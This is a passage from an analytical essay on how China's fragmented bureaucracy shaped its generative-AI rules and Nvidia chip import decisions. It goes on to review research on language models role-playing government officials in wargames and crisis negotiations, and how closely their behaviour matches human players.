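| Ministries of public security and state security | Policing, surveillance and counter-espionage |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade talks, foreign investment and export controls |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI |
| Provinces and cities | Land, power and subsidies for data centres and companies |
| Party commissions | Priorities that cut across these bodies |

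The CAC has more power than an ordinary regulator because it is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi heads. The army answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi also heads, and not to the State Council. A dispute between the army and a civilian ministry may therefore have to go to Xi.

### One rule, two versions

China's 2023 rules for generative AI are a rare case in which outsiders can compare an early version with the final text. Chinese rules often develop slowly. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how face-swapping videos alarmed the public and regulators, and how these concerns moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. Regulators took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical organisations to study other options.

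Chinese regulators moved faster on chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version followed three months later, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls unusually quick.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
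| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Public services only, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
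| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fines |
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other bodies |

The draft set requirements that no developer could meet, because nobody can check that billions of web pages are true. The final text instead requires developers to make an effort.

The six additional bodies were the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Several of them are responsible for economic growth or research. The CAC, which is in charge of controlling information, wrote a strict draft, and the text was milder by the time offices with other goals had signed it. This looks like what fragmented authoritarianism would predict. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) found that comments from outside the CAC, including some from research institutes affiliated with the MIIT, appear to have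 influenced the revisions.

However, the signatures do not show who asked for which change. Companies and academics also commented on the draft, and the CAC could have softened it without pressure from another ministry. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as a makeshift attempt to assert control while companies rushed into the market. If so, the CAC may simply have corrected a hurried text.

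Later rules have also involved several offices. In May 2026, the consultancy Trivium China reported that the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT had jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In the document, they promised both faster development and stronger security. This time there was no stricter version from one office to compare with it, so any disagreement over how to balance the two goals was not visible.

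### Which chips may companies buy?

The dispute over Nvidia's chips is a better example of offices acting separately. After the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025) relays a Financial Times account of what followed. The CAC told companies to stop buying H20s, the MIIT privately reinforced the warning, and the NDRC asked companies to avoid all Nvidia chips. The ministries of commerce and foreign affairs were friendlier to Nvidia because they wanted to reassure foreign businesses during trade talks. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, drawing on the same story, dates the CAC's instruction to within a week of Lutnick's remarks.

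China's commerce minister met Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 17 July to discuss cooperation on AI (Chen, 2025). In the same week or so, another part of the government began telling Huang's customers not to buy. On 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia over claims that someone could track its chips or switch them off remotely, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Nvidia denied the claims.

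The restrictions then spread. Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025) reported in *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* that in September the CAC told companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, and that the companies told their suppliers to stop work. By November, new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *China blocks ByteDance from Nvidia chip use* (2025).

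Trump's decision in December to allow H200 sales reopened the question. The NDRC and the MIIT called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many they needed, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*. Officials considered a quota tied to how many Chinese chips each company bought. In mid-January 2026, customs officers told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026) quotes a person briefed on the matter who called this "basically a ban for now". About two weeks later, the government approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for three companies, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

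Approval did not guarantee that the chips would be delivered. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the company had yet to earn anything from the H200 in China and that she was unsure whether any imports would be allowed, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). American officials caused some of the delay. Wang and Delach note in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the State Department had pushed for tighter conditions and a security review.

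| Stage in 2026 | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies by January | More than 2 million |
| Chinese approval for three companies, late January | More than 400,000 |
| Total that officials were considering in July | Perhaps under 200,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | About 20,000 |

Companies may have ordered more chips than they needed, since buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for too much. The last row also leaves out chips outside the mainland. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* reports that regulators had told companies they could use H200s in Hong Kong, but that the city lacked the data centres to take many of them. It adds that purchases needed approval from the NDRC, which had told companies to avoid all Nvidia chips.

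In September 2026, the MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy a new Nvidia workstation chip, the RTX Pro 5500, and told some companies that the government intended to allow the purchases. ByteDance hoped to buy about a million, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A year earlier, the CAC had blocked a chip of the same general type.

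#### What the companies wanted

Cloud companies wanted Nvidia's chips mainly for training large models. In interviews that Geopolitechs summarises, one of their representatives said that Chinese chips matched only the H20 and that the H200 was commercially the best choice. Some companies also had a competitive reason to avoid Huawei, the main domestic supplier. An analyst observes in Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* that Huawei sells cloud services and AI models as well as chips, so Alibaba and Tencent would be depending on a rival if they bought its chips.

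Huawei gains from a ban on foreign chips, while Alibaba has interests on both sides because it designs its own chips. Chinese companies therefore follow the state only in a limited sense. They obeyed the CAC within days but kept asking for foreign chips, and the growing shortage of computing power helped persuade officials to let some in.

#### Split or strategy?

A united government could have produced most of this if it wanted both a domestic chip industry and strong AI companies, and adjusted imports as supplies changed. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* interprets the policy this way. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, suggested in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that confusion about the rules was useful because it pushed enough buyers towards Huawei to buy all the chips it could make, while others could still buy H20s.

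Changes in China's policy are weak evidence that its government is divided, because circumstances changed too. Offices giving different advice in the same weeks would be better evidence, and July 2025 is the closest example. But the claim of a split then rests largely on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and a united government could also have its trade officials reassure a company while its regulators threaten it. The January customs ban also has two plausible explanations. It might have been a temporary measure while ministries argued over a quota, or a way to put pressure on Nvidia before Huang's visit.

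Even if the government was united, its behaviour would surprise many players. Chinese officials turned away chips that their own companies wanted, accepting slower progress in the hope of depending less on the United States. A team that wants the most powerful AI as soon as possible will buy every chip it can.

### Disputes that nobody publishes

Chinese officials often use "window guidance", telling a company in a meeting or call what to do without publishing an order. The sources for Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. When a reporter asked whether the government had told companies to avoid the H20, a foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about it. Unwritten instructions also give companies little to challenge in court and historians few records to study.

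In the United States, an official had to explain the Anthropic shutdown to a congressional committee, and someone leaked the draft executive order. Reporters on Chinese chip policy, by contrast, rely heavily on people in or near the companies. Those people know which office called them but usually not who objected at the meeting beforehand, so the instruction sounds to them like the decision of a unified government.

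Uneven reporting could make China's government look much more united than it is. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each have 20 serious disputes over AI in a year, and reporters learn of half the American ones and a tenth of the Chinese ones. Readers will hear about ten disputes in Washington and two in Beijing. They would also hear about two in Beijing if China had only four disputes and reporters learned of half of them, so they can't tell how united China's government is from the number of disputes reported.

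Some disagreement is visible to people who read Chinese. Wang and Delach found arguments for and against buying Nvidia's H200 chips in official newspapers and other influential commentary. Supporters stressed the shortage of computing power. Opponents feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, that imports would take sales from Chinese chipmakers, and that developers would become tied to Nvidia's software. These articles show the arguments but not which ministries were making them.

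The mostly Western players of Intelligence Rising may have portrayed a steady China partly because these disputes are kept secret. They would have read far less about fights between the NDRC and the CAC than about fights in Washington. Organisers could test this by giving the same Chinese roles to people who have worked in Chinese ministries or technology companies, and seeing whether they disagree with each other more often.

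### Steadier on what matters most?

Central control may still make China steadier in pursuing the goals its leaders care about most. Every reported version of the chip policy, whether a ban, a quota or a limited approval, had self-sufficiency as its long-term aim. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July approvals as a temporary way to ease a shortage. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, while the American presidency has changed parties three times. Chinese companies also stopped their Nvidia orders when the CAC told them to, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court.

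These are good reasons to expect fewer reversals of the kind that follow American elections in games, but they don't rule out sudden ones. In December 2022, China's government abandoned most of its "zero-Covid" restrictions within weeks, after defending them for almost three years. A leader whom nobody can easily block can keep a policy for a long time and then drop it quickly.

A single player may therefore represent China's long-term aims reasonably well, but not how its government carries them out. An American team could have correctly expected China to keep pushing for domestic chips throughout 2025 and 2026, but could not have predicted from that whether a shipment of H200s would clear customs in a given month. A facilitator could keep one leader and add a planning ministry that sets quotas and a cyberspace regulator that can halt purchases.

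Adding Huawei to a game whose only Chinese company is Tencent would also help. Tencent wants imported chips, but Huawei loses sales to them, so without Huawei no company in the game has a reason to argue for keeping them out.

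## What happens when language models play the officials?

Adding Huawei or a planning ministry to a game requires more players, and measuring its effect requires running the game dozens of times. The four-version test of the takeover scenario alone would need about 180 games. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could probably play all 180 overnight. The results would be useful only if simulated officials disagree for roughly the reasons people do.

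### How software plays a government

In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) describe Snow Globe, a system they built at IQT Labs, which is part of an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. To play the takeover with it, an organiser would first write a persona for each official, a short text describing who that official is and what they want. On each turn, the software sends the model the defence secretary's persona, a record of the game so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" It does the same for the president and the regulator.

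The software then has to turn several answers into one government decision. One member of the team, also played by the model, acts as leader and combines the members' answers into a joint response. Finally, a simulated moderator decides what happens. Hogan and Brennen instruct it to combine everyone's plans into a story of the next month. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to produce riots or accidents that nobody planned. In RAND's early games, this was the job of "Nature". The organiser can also keep a separate record for each player, so that, for example, only the regulator knows about a failed safety test.

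The leader's step limits how much friction the government can have. The members answer separately and never reply to one another, and the leader always returns a response. So the government cannot miss a deadline or fail to decide, however much its members disagree, and the regulator's objection is lost unless the leader's text includes it.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares voting, consensus and an "authoritarian judge" among agents that all run on the same model, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets agents elect a leader. Neither simulates a state, but the choice of decision rule would strongly affect the three offices whose preferences formed a cycle over whether to nationalise a company, license it or leave it alone. The order of the votes would determine the policy if they voted,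 they would have no policy if they needed consensus, and a judge could impose any of the three options.

Snow Globe's own exercise about AI used none of these features. In HAIWIRE, a group of people draws an AI incident at random and responds to a series of complications, which takes twenty minutes or more. The simulation takes less than one minute, but Hogan and Brennen used a single simulated player to represent the whole group, so it had no separate engineer and lawyer who might have argued about whether to disclose the incident.

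They did write separate personas for another exercise, about information technology. The "data scientist" was more likely to raise concerns about training data, and the "lawyer" to mention legal compliance. This resembles the pattern in the Cold War records, but there is no sign in the exercise that the two personas wanted different outcomes.

### Two councils in one crisis

Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, compared a human government with a simulated one in a game at George Mason University in December 2023. Nine people with experience in national security, law or government played the deputies who prepare decisions for the US National Security Council. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played the same nine deputies and wrote their joint recommendation. It was told nothing about them except their titles. Both groups faced a crisis that began with a disabled American destroyer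 near Taiwan. University staff played China and responded to each group separately over three turns.

The AI council listed actions of nearly every kind, including diplomacy, cyber defence, evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a publicity campaign. The human council chose a few priorities, such as reaching the destroyer, escorting merchant ships through the strait and, later, imposing massive sanctions. Afterwards, the human players said they would probably have considered some of the AI's extra ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff had suggested them.

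A long list can also be a way to avoid an argument, because no deputy loses if the Treasury's sanctions, the State Department's diplomacy and the Pentagon's preparations all go on it. Such a list had no drawback under the rules, since the organisers assumed that the government would carry out every recommendation in full. Under Intelligence Rising's limit of two actions a turn, the simulated deputies would have had to leave out most of their ideas, and any differences between them would have been easier to see.

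The organisers tried to measure those differences by asking every deputy, human or simulated, to rank seven goals from the standpoint of their own office alone. GPT-4 supplied rankings for only four of its nine deputies on the first turn and for none on the second. On the third, the organisers forgot to ask. There is therefore no way to compare how divided the two councils were.

China invaded two small islands held by Taiwan in the game against the AI council but backed down against the human council. Jaffer and Jones attribute this largely to the human council's greater willingness to threaten force. Each council played only once, though, and the China team, made up of Americans, was not fully separated from the human council's meetings.

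### Russia without the friction

The same institute had ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, play Russia in a November 2025 game. In the game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries responded to a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

The designers listed Russian institutions and gave each a weight, with the largest going to Vladimir Putin's regime. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic protests grew. Each turn, the model wrote a one-line summary of each institution's position. It then had to announce a single decision that expressed unified national intent.

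Weights like these still leave the state a unitary actor, because adding weighted scores always gives one consistent ranking. Suppose Russia's defence ministry scores blocking a Norwegian inspection at 9 and waiting at 5, while its foreign ministry scores them at 2 and 8. With weights of 0.4 for the defence ministry and 0.6 for the foreign ministry, blocking gets 4.8 and waiting gets 6.8. Raising only the defence ministry's weight to 0.5 moves the totals to 5.7 and 7.3, so Russia still waits and the defence ministry complies.

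Wolfe reports that the small adjustments did not meaningfully change how the simulated Russia behaved. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised its mixture of legal claims, energy cuts and deniable operations, but found it too measured. They also found that it lacked the bottlenecks, corruption and misleading reports that hamper real Russian operations. Wolfe calls the result a "frictionless state apparatus".

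Russia's unity is poor evidence of what language models can do, because the designers required it. NATO's members, by contrast, had thirty minutes to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. Russia's moves divided them. After Russia answered a Norwegian boarding attempt with a protest at the United Nations and staged video footage, some attachés wanted to keep pressing and others urged restraint. Under these rules, Russia would have looked quicker and more coherent than NATO whoever played it, just as China does in games that split only the United States.

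### Harmony in one design, deadlock in another

The clearest comparison of simulated and human discussion is dated, because it used models from 2024 and earlier. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play the Hoover Institution's game about a crisis near Taiwan. They also simulated 80 games for each set-up they tested, with ten teams of six under each of eight versions of the scenario. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in each game one model wrote the whole conversation among the six players.

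The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. They usually named an option and gave arguments for and against it, but barely responded to the previous speaker except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It persisted when they told the model that the players had to discuss the matter to reach agreement. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. Hoover's briefing asks players to leave internal politics aside, but the experts played the same game and still had real discussions.

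The simulated players' decisions looked more human than their conversations. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A researcher who checked only the final choices could have missed how little the simulated players argued. When the model wrote out a discussion instead of stating the team's decision directly, it chose more actions and more aggressive ones. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought their aggressiveness closer to the experts'.

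In *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024), members of a simulated Intelligence Committee stated their positions and answered one another over three rounds, both cooperating and arguing.

Newer models can produce discord rather than harmony. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, simulated a regulator negotiating with four other parties, each with private goals and limits. Two scenarios concerned restrictions on banks' trading, one with the industry divided and the other with it united through its trade association. A third concerned emergency electricity cuts. The parties had 15 turns, after which the regulator would decide anything unresolved. Andric ran the negotiations with models from four families, including GPT-5.2, and counted an agreement only when parties conceded or supported a proposal near the end.

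| Scenario | Agreements without private notes | Agreements with private notes |
|---|---|---|
| Trading rules, divided industry | 1 of 105 | 43 of 60 |
| Trading rules, united industry | 0 of 105 | 45 of 60 |
| Electricity cuts | 0 of 105 | 53 of 60 |

The notes were a short form that each agent filled in before acting, listing its own concessions, the others' concessions and the open issues. Giving agents a ready-made summary did not help, nor did turning on the models' reasoning modes. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-offer on every turn of every game. DeepSeek's model looked much more lifelike. Its agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of the electricity games and never followed the same path twice, but never reached a deal.

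Simple programs with no language model show that the deadlock was avoidable. A set of programs that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 games. Programs that conceded only after another program had done so never agreed.

Uniting the industry hardly changed the results. With notes, the parties agreed in 72 per cent of games when the industry was divided and 75 per cent when it was united. This comparison is the closest any of these simulations comes to testing a divided state, but it is a poor test because both versions had the same five seats, the divided parties were banks and lobbyists rather than parts of a state, and 60 games of each could miss a moderate effect. The notes had a much larger effect, on both agreement and delay. In the divided-industry scenario, Google's Gemini used all 15 turns in every game without notes and in 47 per cent of games with them.

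Neither column looks like human bargaining. Andric cites research that found about a third of real negotiated rulemakings in the United States reached full consensus. Andric treats both the near-universal failure and the lopsided mix of compromises as reasons for distrust.

The simulated officials in Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game agreed too easily, while those in Andric's games hardly ever agreed without notes. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all the lines in the Taiwan game, whereas each of Andric's negotiators had private limits to defend and lost nothing by holding out. The scenarios and models also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause. An organiser could test the explanation by playing the takeover twice with the same model, once with a single prompt that writes every official's part and once with a separate prompt for each official.

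### Are newer models closer to people?

Much of the recent work gives each country one decision-maker, so it offers no evidence on whether simulated officials quarrel. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does this for military conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) do it for nuclear crises.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of American MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the opening round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the next. These figures are hard to judge because two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other. The models' explanations stressed stability and coordination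 and contained little adversarial reasoning.

The models matched the students most closely in an exercise about a wildfire, the only one with separate government agencies and companies as players. These included the federal disaster agency FEMA, the weather agency NOAA, Amazon and a power utility. The result is weak evidence that models do well at domestic politics, because the exercise had only one round and the models generally matched people better in opening rounds. Agencies also have less to fight about when putting out a fire than when deciding who will control an AI company.

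The models also agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. For a simulated cabinet, the similarity among copies of one model matters more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using a game about an AI race. Each player ran a company and repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that could make the winner lose everything. They sorted 340 human records and 420 records from seven models by what happened in the first five rounds, and found eleven common patterns.

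People showed all eleven patterns. Every game played by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fitted one of three. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied, and its average rate of unsafe choices, 54 per cent, was close to the human 56 per cent. But over half of its games fitted none of the patterns, so a model may match the human average while playing in an unusual way.

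Officials in a cabinet can disagree much less if they are only slightly more alike. Suppose each of four human officials has a 60 per cent chance of favouring a takeover before they talk. They will all start on the same side about 16 per cent of the time. If four copies of a model each have a 90 per cent chance, they will all start on the same side about 66 per cent of the time, and an observer might conclude that the government finds this decision easy.

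Using a different model for each official would bring back some variety, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares such mixtures to diversity in a diplomatic team. However, *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament in which Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and Anthropic's Claude was flexible. If Gemini always played the defence secretary and an OpenAI model always played the diplomat, their disagreements might reflect differences between the models more than differences between the Pentagon and the State Department, so organisers would need to rotate the models through the offices.

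### Quarrels copied from the role sheet

A designer who finds the simulated officials too agreeable can easily make them fight by rewriting their personas. Hogan and Brennen tried this with the leaders of two invented countries that both claimed a province. They ran each combination 20 times.

| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
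| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

Hogan and Brennen present this as evidence that personas can affect outcomes, unlike the pacifist and sociopath personas that Lamparth and colleagues tested. But the hawks' instructions were to pursue their goal even if it required starting a war. The experiment therefore shows that the model followed its instructions, but reveals little about how a leader becomes a hawk.

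*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an account in the CIA's journal of the agency's experience with Snow Globe, describes a test in which people were given personalised AI assistants. The team was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The test used a small model, Mistral 7B, which often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. For a game with six human players in April 2025, the team switched to the larger GPT-4o and offered six ready-made temperaments, including "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Tactician", which responded in distinctive ways. However, these assistants advised human players, and their temperaments did not specify what a defence department knows or whom it answers to.

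Newer models can also follow a persona closely. In Pham and colleagues' races with three to five companies, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose unsafe development 6 per cent of the time with a cautious persona and 63 per cent of the time with a bold one. A designer who writes "hawkish" on the defence secretary's sheet should expect the model to play the role that way.

Leaving the word out may not be enough, because the model's training text is full of hawkish generals and cautious diplomats. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, which simulates a dispute over Greenland, says its own results reflect patterns in the training data about how leaders are expected to behave. Real officials often defy those expectations, as they did in the Cold War crises and in the 2026 disputes over AI.

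Organisers can check for this by giving each simulated official the duties and information of an office but no goals. They can then test, as with human players, whether the defence secretary and the diplomat simply act as hawk and dove or differ mainly in the subjects they raise.

For research on bureaucratic friction, stereotyped conflict is a more dangerous fault than excessive agreement because it is harder to spot. A reader can see from a transcript that six officials are politely agreeing, but a researcher can mistake a heated argument between a hawkish defence secretary and a cautious regulator for the friction they hoped to find.

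Replaying a game hundreds of times does not remove either fault. It gives a precise measure of what one model does with one set of instructions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the decisions. Researchers also have little to check the results against. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) points out that national security strategy often lacks stable, observable baselines for judging how far to trust a simulation.

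Games played by language models are safer to use for comparing rules than for predicting how often governments quarrel. If requiring Congress's consent cuts the rate of successful takeovers from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, and a similar drop appears with several models and several wordings of each role, the rule probably has a large effect within the game, though both rates may be wrong for the real United States. A few sessions with human players could show whether they respond to the rule the same way.
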